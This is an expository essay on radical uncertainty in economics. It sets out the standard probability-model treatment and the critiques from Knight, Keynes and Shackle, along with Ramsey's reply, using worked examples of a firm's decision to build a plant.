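# Radical uncertainty: the case against probability models in economics and policy

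## What a probability model is and what its critics deny

A person faces radical uncertainty when they cannot list all the possible outcomes of a decision, or have no adequate basis for giving them probabilities. Economists have argued for a century about how common this is. Economists and policy analysts usually describe an unknown future with a probability model, which lists every possible outcome and assigns each a probability, with the probabilities summing to one. Critics from John Maynard Keynes to John Kay and Mervyn King, whose book *Radical Uncertainty* appeared in 2020, argue that many important decisions do not fit this description. Defenders answer that anyone who has to choose is already weighing chances, and may as well state the probabilities explicitly.

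The directors of a firm, for example, must decide whether to build a $100 million plant. Once the money is spent, the firm could recover almost none of it, and the plant has to earn back its cost over twenty years.

### The standard treatment

In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson breaks a decision problem into options, states and outcomes. The options here are to build or not. The states are the facts that determine which outcome each option leads to. For simplicity, we can treat them as levels of demand over the twenty years. The outcomes are what the firm ends up with.

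The directors first list the possible outcomes of building the plant, which are strong, moderate and weak demand. They give each outcome a probability, and the three must sum to one. Then they estimate the net gain or loss from each outcome in today's money, after subtracting the cost of the plant. Finally, they multiply each gain or loss by its probability and add the results.

| Demand | Probability | Value ($ million) | Probability × value |
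|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.2 | +200 | +40 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | +50 | +25 |
| Weak | 0.3 | −100 | −30 |
| Total | 1.0 | | +35 |

Not building yields zero, so under the rule the directors should build. The expected utility of an option is Σ pₖ · u(Oₖ), where pₖ is the probability of outcome Oₖ and u(Oₖ) is its utility, a measure of how desirable it is. Utility need not be proportional to money. If losing $100 million would bankrupt the firm, the directors might count that outcome as −250 instead of −100. The expected utility of building would then be −10, so they should not build, even though the probabilities are unchanged.

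The mathematics puts few restrictions on the numbers in the probability column. Under the axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, no probability is negative, the probabilities in the whole list add up to one, and the probability that one or the other of two mutually exclusive outcomes occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The chance that the plant does not lose money is therefore 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. A pessimist who wrote 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 would also satisfy the axioms, and would get an expected value of −77.5.

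The directors don't need to know the probabilities exactly, though. If the probability of strong demand stays at 0.2 and some probability moves from moderate to weak demand, building remains the better option until the probability of weak demand reaches about 0.53. A director who is sure only that weak demand is less likely than not can therefore still decide. A probability model can help with a decision like this one without being accurate to the second decimal place, although critics sometimes write as if it couldn't.

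### What the 0.3 could mean

Where the 0.3 comes from and what would make it right depend on what a probability is. Philosophers have several answers, three of which matter here.

On the frequency view, 0.3 is a proportion within a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. The number is right if 30 in every 100 comparable plants met weak demand. Somebody must decide which plants are comparable before counting them, and that decision cannot itself be made by counting. The proportion will differ between plants in the same industry, plants built by the same firm and plants finished just before a recession. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), Alan Hájek gives the example of his own chance of living to 80, which differs depending on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors.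 If the class is narrowed to this plant alone, the frequency can only be 0 or 1. Small classes can also mislead, since a fair coin can land heads nine times in ten tosses.

The American economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, considered nearly the same decision, whether a manufacturer should enlarge his works. He granted that one could always find a class of similar cases by defining similarity loosely enough, and so could ask what proportion of factory extensions succeed, but he found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the answer. That now looks hasty, because a base rate for large projects is at least a check on an optimistic board. But Knight was right that most directors would give far more weight to their own judgement of the case.

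On the logical view, 0.3 measures how strongly the available evidence supports the hypothesis of weak demand, and whether that number is right does not depend on how the directors feel. Keynes held a version of this view, though he thought that many such relations have no numerical value. Even when a value exists, it is hard to find. An old rule is to treat outcomes as equally probable when there is no reason to favour any of them. Applied to the plant, it gives each outcome a probability of one third and an expected value of +50. If an analyst splits weak demand into two outcomes, "customers switch to imports" and "customers switch to a substitute", each of the four outcomes now gets a quarter. The total probability of weak demand rises to a half, and the expected value falls to +12.5. Adding a third cause of weak demand lowers it to −10. The advice has then changed from building the plant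 to not building it, although the firm has learned nothing about the market.

On the third view, 0.3 is a subjective probability, meaning a person's degree of belief. One way to measure it is by betting. A director believes to degree 0.3 that demand will be weak if she would either buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if demand is weak. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed this view in the 1920s and 1930s, argued that people whose beliefs break the rules of probability expose themselves to a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. But consistency with these rules is a weak test, because after reading the same market report one director can say 0.3 and another 0.9 without either being inconsistent. Hájek writes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the extreme subjectivist lacks "an analogue of truth".

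Calibration partly provides one. It is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. Suppose the firm's planner made these ten forecasts last January.

| Forecast for the year | Stated probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| The building permit arrives by June | 80% | Yes |
| The steel supplier delivers on time | 80% | Yes |
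| The largest customer renews its contract | 80% | No |
| Wages rise by less than 4% | 80% | Yes |
| The bank keeps the credit line open | 80% | Yes |
| A rival announces a new plant | 20% | No |
| Dockers strike at the main port | 20% | No |
| Electricity prices rise by over 10% | 20% | Yes |
| The finance director leaves | 20% | No |
| The government changes the import duty | 20% | No |

In the table, four of the five 80% events happened, and so did one of the five 20% events, so the planner is perfectly calibrated. A colleague who gave every event a 50% chance would also be perfectly calibrated, since five of the ten happened, but the board would not have learned which events were more likely. Ten forecasts are also too few to judge calibration reliably. A planner whose "80%" events happen only 60% of the time would still get at least four out of five about one time in three.

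These events have little in common, which is why calibration matters so much to the dispute. Calibration groups cases by who judged them and the confidence they stated, so the events need not be alike. Knight saw this possibility when he observed that people assess a man's judgement within a field by how his earlier judgements turned out, and that businesses hire on that basis. But a good record on one-year questions may not be evidence of skill on twenty-year questions, and this is hard to check because a director will see the results of very few twenty-year forecasts in a career.

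### Three separate denials

Critics of probability models usually make three claims together: that nobody can list all the possible outcomes, that the probabilities have no adequate basis, and that the process generating the outcomes changes. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

The directors' list included strong, moderate and weak demand. It left out the possibility that a regulator might find the plant's main chemical toxic in year nine and order a clean-up, because nobody has yet suspected the chemical. Stefánsson calls this "unawareness", and his example is solar geo-engineering, which plausibly involves important states and outcomes that no one has considered. In *Risk and uncertainty*, an account of Keynes's thinking, Sheila Dow (2019) concludes that we cannot assign a numerical probability to any one outcome without knowing the range of possible outcomes.

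The list of strong, moderate and weak demand is logically complete if the directors draw the boundaries properly, since a toxic chemical is then just one possible cause of weak demand. But the $100 million loss assigned to weak demand may then be too small, because a clean-up order might cost several times that. Adding a fourth line called "anything else" also leaves the directors with a value they can't estimate. If they give it a probability of 0.1 and scale the other three down to make room, the expected value of building is $31.5 million plus a tenth of the value of "anything else", and building is the better option only if that unknown value is above −$315 million. The directors can choose the probability, with some discomfort, but they have no basis for choosing the value.

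Decision-makers can sometimes limit their losses from an outcome they did not list. Limited liability, for example, caps what shareholders can lose, though it does not protect the town downstream. The list also need not be endless. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe the task as accounting for the ways the world might be in as much detail as is relevant. The critics' objection is therefore strong when an unlisted outcome could have reversed the decision, and much weaker when it would only have changed the size of a gain.

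A separate complaint concerns the basis of the probabilities. Even if the list is complete and the values are right, someone still has to choose a number, such as 0.3, for each probability. Knight introduced what are now the standard terms for this problem. He used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured because the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar cases is known, and "uncertainty" for the kind that can't be measured. Knight thought the second kind arose when a situation was too unusual to group with others, and that this was true of most business decisions.

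Stefánsson's illustration is a bet on a football match. The bettor knows that the home team will win, lose or draw, but the result may depend on an injury or a red card whose probability is hard to know. John Kay, summarising the book he wrote with King, goes further and says that "making up numbers" does not help anyone to understand or manage such cases. He especially criticises simulations that draw thousands of values from invented distributions, because many guesses about the same thing are still guesses. His main example is the coronavirus pandemic. People widely expected a pandemic of some kind, but he thinks it makes no sense to ask what the probability was of an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019. The example is less clear than he suggests, because few planners needed a probability for that city and that month. They needed one for some serious pandemic within a few decades, and the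 three influenza pandemics of the twentieth century provided at least some data for estimating it.

How far the complaint holds depends on whether the 0.3 is a claim about frequencies or a report of belief. As a claim about frequencies, it may be false, or there may be no sensible class of cases for it to describe. As a report of belief, it cannot lack a basis in the same way, because the director does believe something. Milton Friedman, whom Kay quotes and disagrees with, said that we may treat people as if they gave numerical probabilities to every conceivable event. Knight would have conceded part of this. He insisted that the businessman estimates both his chances and how far to trust that estimate, and that his actions depend as much on the second judgement as on the first. But he objected to calling the result a measurement. There are also intermediate cases. Stefánsson describes a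 patient who learns that an operation succeeded for 99% of a million people like her. Her own true chance may be unknowable, but it would still be reasonable for her to act on 99%. The evidence about the plant is much weaker, but the difference is one of degree.

Finally, the critics deny that past frequencies are a reliable guide when the process behind them can change. Suppose the firm has forty years of monthly demand records for every product. It has plenty of frequencies, but the worry is that they describe a market that will not exist in year fifteen. Dow traces this idea to Keynes, who saw the social world as "organic", meaning that the relations between its parts can themselves change. Kay therefore allows probabilities where a process is known to be stationary, which means roughly that its statistical properties stay the same over time. This is true of card games and very nearly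 true of motor accidents.

Part of the change comes from people acting on the forecast, whereas predictions about a die don't affect how it lands. Suppose a consultancy publishes a report predicting strong demand and high prices. The firm builds a plant, as do three rivals who bought the same report, and the four plants together produce a glut. The prediction was reasonable when the consultants made it, but it failed because the firms believed it.

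However, change alone does not rule out a probability model. Knight pointed out that if all change followed known laws, people could foresee it, and it would create no special difficulty. An analyst can also include the rivals in the model and assign probabilities to how many will build. This is often worth doing, but it raises the earlier questions again, because the analyst now needs a complete list of the ways the market might change and some basis for their probabilities.

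### What evidence bears on them

A critic who says it is impossible to list every outcome should be able to produce cases in which competent people wrote a list beforehand and left out something decisive. Documents from the time are better evidence than recollections, because after an event it is easy to find someone who had thought of it, or to forget that the board had.

The most direct evidence on whether the numbers have a basis is the calibration of people who put probabilities on events with no close precedents. If their 70% events happen about 70% of the time, over hundreds of questions, the numbers have some basis, even if nobody can say what it is. Conceptual argument also matters, because part of the disagreement is over what counts as a basis. The natural way to test whether change undermines a model is to fit the model to one stretch of data and see whether it holds in the next.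 Long runs of market prices and economic forecasts allow this, and mathematics can show what goes wrong when someone applies an average from one kind of process to another.

A single outcome is weak evidence against a probability forecast. Suppose the firm builds the plant and demand is weak. The directors gave weak demand a probability of 0.3, and events with that probability happen fairly often. A single result can refute a forecast only if the forecast was zero or one.

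Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016) write in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure* that the failure of a forecast "need not impugn a forecasting model, although it may". The firm's model of how customers respond to price could be accurate, and the forecast could still fail because a new tariff lowered sales at every price. Castle, Hendry and Martinez add that the story told with the forecast and the policy that rested on it rarely survive such a failure. Hendry and Mizon (2012) note that almost none of the structural models that central banks relied on forecast the financial crisis of 2008, but they argue that understanding how an economy works does not guarantee forecasting it accurately.

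The caution applies to successes as well. If the firm's plant pays off, that does not show that its probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 were right. In *Evaluating a Model by Forecast Performance*, Clements and Hendry (2005) discuss three economists who argued that their model's good forecasts supported the theory of wages on which they had based it. Clements and Hendry deny that forecasting performance is a good way to judge models in general.

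Repeated misses are much harder to explain away than a single one. If outcomes that planners gave a 5% chance happen a third of the time, across many firms and methods, the probabilities were inaccurate. This doesn't settle whether better ones were available. A Bayesian will say that the planners should have been less confident, and will offer wider distributions. The critic has to show that nobody could have known how much wider to make them.

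## Keynes: beliefs about the future without numerical grounds

John Maynard Keynes thought that people's evidence often doesn't support any numerical probability, however carefully they reason. He argued this in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), which grew out of work he had begun in 1906. In the 1930s he used a related idea to explain why investment can collapse and put people out of work. Scholars still disagree about how closely the two ideas are related.

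### Probabilities without numbers

In the Treatise, Keynes took the logical view of probability and wrote the relation between the evidence, h, and the conclusion, a, as a/h. It equals 1 when the conclusion follows with certainty from the evidence and 0 when the two contradict each other, and most arguments fall between. He compared probability to distance. A town is distant only from some other place, and weak demand for the firm's plant is probable only relative to particular evidence, such as a market report and order book. If a second report arrives, the directors have a new probability, but the old one is still correct relative to the old evidence. On this view, if two directors who know the same things arrive at 0.3 and 0.9, at least one of them has made a mistake.

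Keynes thought that only some of these relations have numerical values. The clearest cases are those where the possibilities divide into equally probable alternatives, as with a fair die. In other cases, people can rank two probabilities without being able to measure the difference between them. For example, a picture is more likely to be by a certain painter if it has one more of his characteristic marks, but nobody can say how much more likely.

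Sometimes probabilities cannot even be ranked. Keynes gave the example of a walker who sees that the barometer is high but the clouds are black. The walker has no common unit for weighing the two signs, so he may be unable to say whether rain is more likely than not, less likely than not, or as likely as not. Keynes advised deciding on a whim whether to take an umbrella. A forecaster with records of what happened on such days could give a number, but Keynes would have answered that the records are new evidence, so the probability given those records is a different one.

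Lloyd's of London would insure almost anything at a stated price, but Keynes argued that this did not show that every probability could be given a number. He cited the rates Lloyd's quoted in August 1912 for insurance against each candidate winning the American presidency: 60% for Wilson, 30% for Taft and 20% for Roosevelt. These add up to 110%, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three policies would make 10% whoever won and needed no opinion about the election. The rates would also rise if more people wanted a policy, even if nothing about the election had changed. The argument is only half convincing, because dividing each rate by 1.1 gives 55%, 27% and 18%, which is at least a rough estimate of each candidate's chances. But Keynes was right that an insurer's willingness to quote a price shows only that it thinks the price is high enough.

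Keynes found a better example in *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911). The actor Seymour Hicks was to choose twelve winners from the last fifty women in a newspaper beauty competition. The organisers did not give one of the fifty a reasonable opportunity to appear before him, and a jury awarded her £100. The defence argued that nobody could calculate her chance, since it depended on Hicks's taste. One appeal judge put the average chance at about one in four. Keynes called this rough justice because it ignored some of the evidence. The woman had come top of her district, which plainly improved her chance, but nobody could say by how much.

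Non-numerical probabilities can still be useful. As Dow notes, Keynes held that people can place many of them between numerical limits. Such limits would be enough for the plant's directors, who only need to know that the probability of weak demand is below about 0.53.

### Weight of argument

Two people can arrive at the same probability from very different amounts of evidence. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence the weight of argument. Speaking metaphorically, he said that probability measures the difference between the favourable and the unfavourable evidence, while weight measures their sum.

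Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, and a player knows only that each ball is as likely to be black as white. For her, the probability that the next ball drawn is white is a half. The person who filled the urn then tells her that it holds fifty of each colour. The probability is still a half, but she now has more evidence for it, which Keynes described as an increase in weight.

The difference appears when she draws balls and puts each one back. If she draws ten white balls in a row and trusts what she heard about the urn, her probability for the next draw stays at a half. If she had started by treating every possible mixture as equally likely, it would now be about 0.92. A Bayesian can therefore argue that a probability model already captures weight, because it determines how far new evidence would move the estimate. Keynes saw the connection but denied that greater weight always brings greater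 precision. The plant's directors might learn that the government will either ban their product or make it compulsory. They would know more than before, but their sales forecast would have a wider margin of error.

Keynes was unsure how important weight was in practice, and he found no principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. There is still no agreed way to measure weight. Crocco (2000), in *The Concept of Degrees of Uncertainty in Keynes, Shackle and Davidson*, adopts a formula from the economist Jochen Runde, which divides relevant knowledge by the sum of relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance. Suppose the directors can answer six of the ten questions they consider relevant, which gives a weight of 0.6. After reading a consultant's report, they can answer one more but have three new questions. They can now answer seven out of thirteen, so the weight has fallen to 0.54.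 This conflicts with Keynes's claim that new relevant evidence always increases weight. But the result depends on how the directors divide up the questions, much as the rule of equal probabilities depends on how they divide up the outcomes. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, defends a different measure, based on how imprecise a probability is.

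### Investors and the beauty contest

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes turned to people who have to act on evidence of low weight. Chapter 12 deals with long-term expectation, which is what investors expect a new factory or mine to earn over its life. Short-term expectations are easier to form because they concern only what a producer will get for the output of equipment he already has. Keynes thought that people, if frank, would admit to knowing little or nothing about what a railway, copper mine or textile factory would earn in ten years' time, or even in five.

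So investors rely on a convention. They assume that the existing state of affairs will continue unless they have a specific reason to expect a change, and that the market price is correct given what is known now. Nobody really believes the first assumption, because experience contradicts it. But the convention works well for an individual shareholder as long as others keep to it. If she can sell next week, she only has to worry about the news before then, not what the shares will be worth in ten years. Shareholders as a group cannot sell out, because somebody must always own the factory.

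Keynes thought that professional investors had a good reason not to correct the errors of ignorant ones. If an investor believes that a share is worth 30 but that the market will price it at 20 in three months, it makes no sense to buy it today at 25. Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average preference of all the entrants. A reader who picks her own favourites will probably lose. She should pick the faces she expects others to pick, but the others are doing the same, so she has to guess what the entrants, on average, expect the average opinion to be. Studying the photographs more closely does not help much. Similarly, a fund manager may estimate a mine's output very well and still misjudge its share price next spring.

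The chapter's evidence is mostly anecdotal. Keynes repeats a report that shares in American ice companies sold for more in summer, when profits were seasonally high, as if buyers ignored the lower profits in winter. He wrote that conclusions about confidence must come mainly from observing markets and business psychology, and his own observations draw on his experience as an investor rather than a systematic study.

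People build factories even though calculation gives them so little guidance. Keynes's explanation was that most decisions with distant consequences probably come from "animal spirits", a spontaneous urge to act, and not from multiplying benefits by their probabilities. In the same chapter he warned against concluding that investors are irrational, as his readers sometimes do, and wrote that long-term expectation is often steady and that people calculate where they can. *From the Treatise of Probability to the General Theory* emphasizes this side of Keynes, arguing that the rational elements in investment decisions normally lead to stability, so that explaining instability requires a specific institutional shock.

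Keynes also listed circumstances that make ignorance of the distant future less damaging. Landlords can pass risk to tenants through long leases, and public utilities have monopolies that practically guarantee part of their earnings. Compound interest also reduces the present value of distant earnings. If a plant earns the same amount every year for twenty years and the interest rate is 10%, the first ten years account for 72% of its present value. The directors' ignorance about year nineteen then matters much less, unless something in that year could cost them far more than the plant normally earns.

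### "We simply do not know"

Keynes (1937) put the point more strongly in *The General Theory of Employment*, a reply to critics of his book of nearly the same title. He did not count roulette as uncertain, nor the drawing of a Victory bond, a government bond that the Treasury repaid by lot. Life expectancy was "only slightly uncertain" and the weather "only moderately uncertain". His most uncertain cases were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for any calculable probability about these.

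People still have to act, and Keynes described three techniques they use to do so while still looking rational. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience would justify. They assume that current prices and output reflect a correct view of future prospects. They also copy other people, because they do not trust their own judgement. The plant's directors might project this year's sales forward, take the high share prices of similar firms as a sign of good prospects, and feel reassured that two rivals are also building.

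Keynes overstated his case if he meant that nothing at all can be said about the probabilities of the most uncertain events. On the same evidence, a European war before 1942 was at least as probable as one before 1938, because the longer period includes the shorter. The Treatise allows comparisons of this kind, though a copper company could not have used them to decide how much to invest.

### From doubt to unemployment

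The techniques fail suddenly because people who are copying one another have few facts to rely on when opinion changes. Keynes argued that people then turn to cash. It earns nothing, so it would be a strange way to store wealth if risks were calculable, but it is safe when people distrust their own forecasts. In a panic more people want to hold cash, but the amount of money has hardly changed, so they cannot all do so. Instead, the interest rate rises because lenders require a greater reward for parting with cash.

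The price of existing factories and other assets then falls because investors expect them to earn less and discount those earnings at a higher rate. Suppose the firm expects its $100 million plant to earn $12 million a year for twenty years. At an interest rate of 8%, these earnings are worth about $118 million today. If the directors lower their forecast to $11 million a year, the value is $108 million. If they keep the forecast but the interest rate rises to 10%, it is $102 million. In either case they would still build. If both happen, the value falls to $94 million and they cancel the plant. Keynes thought the two usually happened together, since the events that make people gloomy about profits also make them want cash.

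The cancelled plant would have paid builders and machine makers, who would have spent most of their wages. In Keynes's simplified example, the public spends nine-tenths of its income, so firms can profitably produce only nine times as much for consumption as for investment. If investment falls by $100 million, total income falls by $1 billion, and firms lay off workers. The economy has some tendency to correct itself, because people with lower incomes need less money for everyday purchases, which frees cash for those who want to hoard it and lets the interest rate fall. But Keynes thought this correction came late and was unreliable.

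Much of this could happen even if everyone used probability models. Directors who raised their probability of weak demand from 0.3 to 0.6 would also cancel the plant. Keynes adds a reason why so many people might revise their estimates so far, at the same time, on so little news. His reason is a good argument that their estimates had little weight, but a weaker argument that they had no probabilities at all.

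### Ramsey's objection

The Cambridge philosopher Broad (1922) wrote in an early review that he was "substantially in agreement" with the logical theory. Ramsey (1926) attacked its foundation in *Truth and Probability*. He could not perceive the logical relations that Keynes described, and he suspected that nobody else could either, because people agreed so little about them. Everyone accepts that a coin has a probability of one half of landing heads, but nobody can say exactly what evidence that judgement rests on. If probability were a logical relation, it should be easiest to see between simple propositions, such as "this is red" and "that is blue", but people have no idea what the relation is in such cases. Ramsey compared this to a world where everyone knew the laws of geometry but could not tell whether an object was round or square.

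Ramsey also argued that the underwriter's arbitrary quotation in Keynes's insurance example need not show that the probability has no number. The underwriter might have a definite degree of belief that he had formed badly. Ramsey concluded that the way to estimate a probability is to imagine having only the evidence in question and ask how confident one would be. He then developed a way to measure that confidence through bets.

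Ramsey's point about perception is hard to answer, since people with the same evidence and similar training often disagree and can't check who has seen the logical relation correctly. But a person can stop believing in logical relations and still doubt that every belief has a precise number. Ramsey accepted that people can measure some beliefs more accurately than others, though he rejected a sharp division between beliefs with numbers and beliefs without them.

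In 1931, after Ramsey's early death, Keynes partly accepted his view of probability. Keynes wrote that the rules for combining probabilities belong to formal logic, but that the degrees of belief people start from are part of their "human outfit", perhaps a product of natural selection. "So far I yield to Ramsey—I think he is right." But he thought Ramsey had not yet managed to separate rational degrees of belief from belief in general, and that calling induction a useful mental habit did not explain what justified it. The blog post *Keynes on Ramsey on Probability* (2014) reprints the passage from Keynes's *Essays in Biography*.

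Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from this short passage. Gerrard (2023), in *Keynes, Ramsey, and Pragmatism*, describes the main positions. Bradley Bateman argues that Keynes came to accept that probabilities are subjective and measurable, and points to the use of mathematical expectation in the General Theory. Anna Carabelli and Rod O'Donnell argue that he kept the logical theory, and O'Donnell tested his view by reading all the available volumes of Keynes's *Collected Writings*. Runde takes a middle position, arguing that Keynes stopped treating probabilities as logical relations but still believed that only some are measurable. Gerrard thinks that Ramsey influenced Keynes's philosophy even more than Bateman allows, but denies that this committed Keynes to measurable probabilities.

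Runde's position fits the texts best. Keynes never mentioned Ramsey's betting method, as Bateman acknowledges. In 1936, five years after the concession, he still wrote that the basis for a strict mathematical expectation did not exist. He also noted in a footnote to chapter 12 that "very uncertain" did not mean "improbable", and referred readers to the Treatise's chapter on weight. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) starts from that footnote. The footnote is strong evidence that Keynes had not abandoned the whole Treatise, though it does not show that he still believed in probability relations that people can perceive.

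### A matter of degree, or all or nothing

Scholars also disagree about how much Keynes thought people could know about matters such as the future price of copper. Dow argues that Keynes saw uncertainty as a matter of degree, with uncertainty falling as the weight of argument rises, and contrasts this with Knight's division into risk and uncertainty. Crocco also defends the idea of degrees of uncertainty, and treats a complete absence of probable knowledge as the extreme case. Keynes's 1937 article supports their reading, since it describes some things as "slightly" or "moderately" uncertain.

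The sentence about copper and war supports a stricter reading. Crocco quotes O'Donnell's view that Keynes meant to rule out rankings as well as numbers in that sentence, leaving what O'Donnell calls "irreducible uncertainty". On this reading, a person either has a probability of some kind or has none, and usually has none for distant events. Paul Davidson, an American post-Keynesian, also takes the stricter view, but he attributes the ignorance to the nature of economic processes. The two readings of the article are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, since a scale can have a lowest point at which a person has no probability at all. It is harder to determine how many decisions belong at that point, since Keynes gave examples but no test.

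Whether uncertainty comes in degrees affects what the directors should do before they build. If it does, another market study may be worth its cost even if it produces no number, because it can narrow the range or justify more confidence in a ranking. If the strict reading is right and demand for their product in year fifteen is like the price of copper, they will learn nothing about that year from the study and would do better to spend the money on a plant they can convert to another use.

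## Shackle: choice by potential surprise instead of probability

Keynes described how people act when they cannot calculate probabilities, but he did not propose anything they could calculate instead. The English economist George Shackle (1903–1992), a leading authority on Keynes, tried to do so in *Expectation in Economics* (1949). He proposed that people compare options by asking how surprised they would be if each outcome came true, given how they see the world now. This potential surprise, as he called it, is zero when a person sees no obstacle to an outcome and highest when she thinks the outcome is impossible.

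### Decisions that nobody can repeat

Shackle began by distinguishing repeatable experiments from crucial decisions, which destroy the circumstances in which they are made. A thousand tosses of a coin are similar enough to count together, and the count is a good guide to the next thousand. An insurer can pool claims in the same way. But if the directors of the $100 million plant go ahead, rivals will respond and customers will sign new contracts. If the plant fails, they can build another, but in a market that already contains the first. Derbyshire (2016), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, gives the example of a government choosing a weapons system. Its enemies develop weapons in response, so it never faces the same choice again.

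This premise is an argument against using frequencies, but it does not rule out subjective probabilities, because a director can have a degree of belief about a one-off event. Shackle therefore needed a second premise, that people have to imagine the outcomes of a crucial decision and can never list them all. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, gives two reasons for this. Some relevant facts already exist but nobody has discovered them, such as the toxicity of the plant's main chemical. Other possibilities do not exist yet, and people will create them later, partly in response to the decision.

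Together the premises lead to what Shackle called a "kaleidic" economy. Each firm's crucial decision changes the circumstances of other firms, which respond in ways the first firm had not listed, and this changes the circumstances again. For a while the responses may be small, so prices and market shares look settled. Then one firm launches a product that makes its rivals' factories obsolete, and the pattern breaks up as it does in a kaleidoscope when somebody turns it. Bank regulation is a slower example. Derbyshire describes regulators who suppress one risk, only for banks to get round the rules and the risk to reappear elsewhere in another form.

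The kaleidoscope illustrates well why a break can come without warning, but it doesn't show how often breaks come. If a market changed fundamentally only once in fifty years, a twenty-year forecast for the plant would usually hold.

### The rules

Decision theorists mostly passed Shackle over. Kwak, in *A Functional Representation of Potential Surprise Ordering*, blames the lack of a clear set of axioms, and also Shackle's own lack of interest in the theory of subjective probability that the American statistician Leonard Savage was developing at the same time. In the 1980s the economist Donald Katzner, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, restated Shackle's theory in mathematical form. His version has three rules, in which s(A) is the potential surprise of a hypothesis A, and rival hypotheses are ones that cannot both be true:

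- s(A) lies between 0 ("perfectly possible") and 1 ("perfectly impossible").
- s(A or B) is the lower of s(A) and s(B).
- In a full set of rival hypotheses, at least one has a surprise of 0.

Suppose snow tomorrow would surprise someone to degree 0.6 and rain to degree 0.1. "Rain or snow" would then surprise them to degree 0.1, because rain alone would make it true. The probabilities of rival outcomes, by contrast, are added together. Shackle objected to this because only one rival can happen, and he thought adding their probabilities treats them all as partly true together. This argument is weak, since adding the probabilities of rain and snow doesn't assume that both will fall. His better argument was that the list of rivals is incomplete.

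Suppose the directors are considering launching a new product. They assign surprises of 0.5 to high sales, 0 to moderate sales and 0.3 to low sales. A colleague who prefers probabilities gives the same outcomes 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Then somebody points out that a rival might win a patent claim and stop the sales. The directors would be only slightly surprised by this, so they give it 0.2 and leave their other values unchanged. Their colleague gives it a probability of 0.1 and has to scale the others down so that the total is still 1.

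| Outcome | Surprise | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High sales | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Moderate sales | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Low sales | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Rival wins patent claim | 0.2 | not listed | 0.1 |

The arithmetic does not require the directors to change any of the three earlier surprises, though Derbyshire allows that they may do so if the news undermines the reasons behind them. The colleague has to cut all three probabilities even if he has learned nothing new about demand. Shackle thought this misrepresented how people think, since a new idea need not make the old ones harder to believe. But the harm is limited, because moderate sales are still two and a half times as probable as high sales.

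Potential surprise is also less stable than it appears in the table. Shackle described belief in a hypothesis with two numbers, the surprise if it is true and the surprise if it is false. The second number equals the lowest surprise of any rival hypothesis. Before anyone mentioned the patent, the directors would have been surprised to degree 0.3 if sales were not moderate, but now they would be surprised only to degree 0.2. Their belief in moderate sales has weakened, much as their colleague's has.

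The rules also treat long chains of events differently from probability. Suppose the launch succeeds only if ten steps go right, and each has a probability of 0.9 once the previous ones have succeeded. The probability of success is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. But if the directors see no obstacle to any of the ten steps, the potential surprise of success is still zero. A planner who used only potential surprise could easily overlook how often complicated projects fail.

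### Focus gain and focus loss

Under expected utility, every outcome affects the choice in proportion to its probability. Shackle thought that people do not decide this way, partly because the average may be something that cannot happen. The plant's expected value of $35 million, for example, was not one of the outcomes on the directors' list. He argued that for each option, the chooser concentrates on the one gain and the one loss that are most arresting, called the focus gain and the focus loss. An outcome is more arresting the larger it is and the less surprising it would be. A billion-dollar gain may not hold anyone's attention if it seems impossible, and a likely gain of ten dollars is too small to matter.

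Kwak points out in *A critical reinterpretation of Shacklean decision theory* that the theory has no fixed formula for how arresting an outcome is. A simple formula, used here for illustration, multiplies the outcome's value by one minus its surprise. Suppose the directors can either launch the new product or refurbish an existing production line.

| Option and outcome | Value ($ million) | Surprise | Value × (1 − surprise) |
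|---|---|---|---|
| Launch: high sales | +80 | 0.5 | +40 |
| Launch: moderate sales | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| Launch: low sales | −40 | 0.3 | −28 |
| Launch: rival wins patent claim | −60 | 0.2 | −48 |
| Refurbish: large saving | +40 | 0.2 | +32 |
| Refurbish: small saving | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| Refurbish: cost overrun | −30 | 0.5 | −15 |

The launch has high sales as its focus gain and the patent claim as its focus loss. The refurbishment has the large saving as its focus gain and the cost overrun as its focus loss. The last column puts these outcomes on a common scale, so the directors can compare 40 and −48 for the launch with 32 and −15 for the refurbishment. Shackle left the choice between the two pairs to the chooser's temperament. A bold director might give losses half the weight of gains. She would then score the launch at 40 − 24 = 16 and the refurbishment at 32 − 7.5 = 24.5, and choose the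 refurbishment.

Before anyone thought of the patent claim, the focus loss of the launch was low sales, at −28. The same director would have scored the launch at 26 and chosen it. Thinking of a new outcome can therefore reverse the decision, even if the potential surprise of every earlier outcome stays the same.

### The outcomes nobody has thought of

Shackle knew that directors who have thought of four outcomes may still have missed a fifth. He therefore added a residual hypothesis to the list, which covers every outcome nobody has thought of. It can have a potential surprise of zero even when every named outcome has a higher one. The directors would then have some doubt about every outcome they had thought of. A probability model can express a similar thought by assigning most of the probability to "anything else", but the analyst has to say how much.

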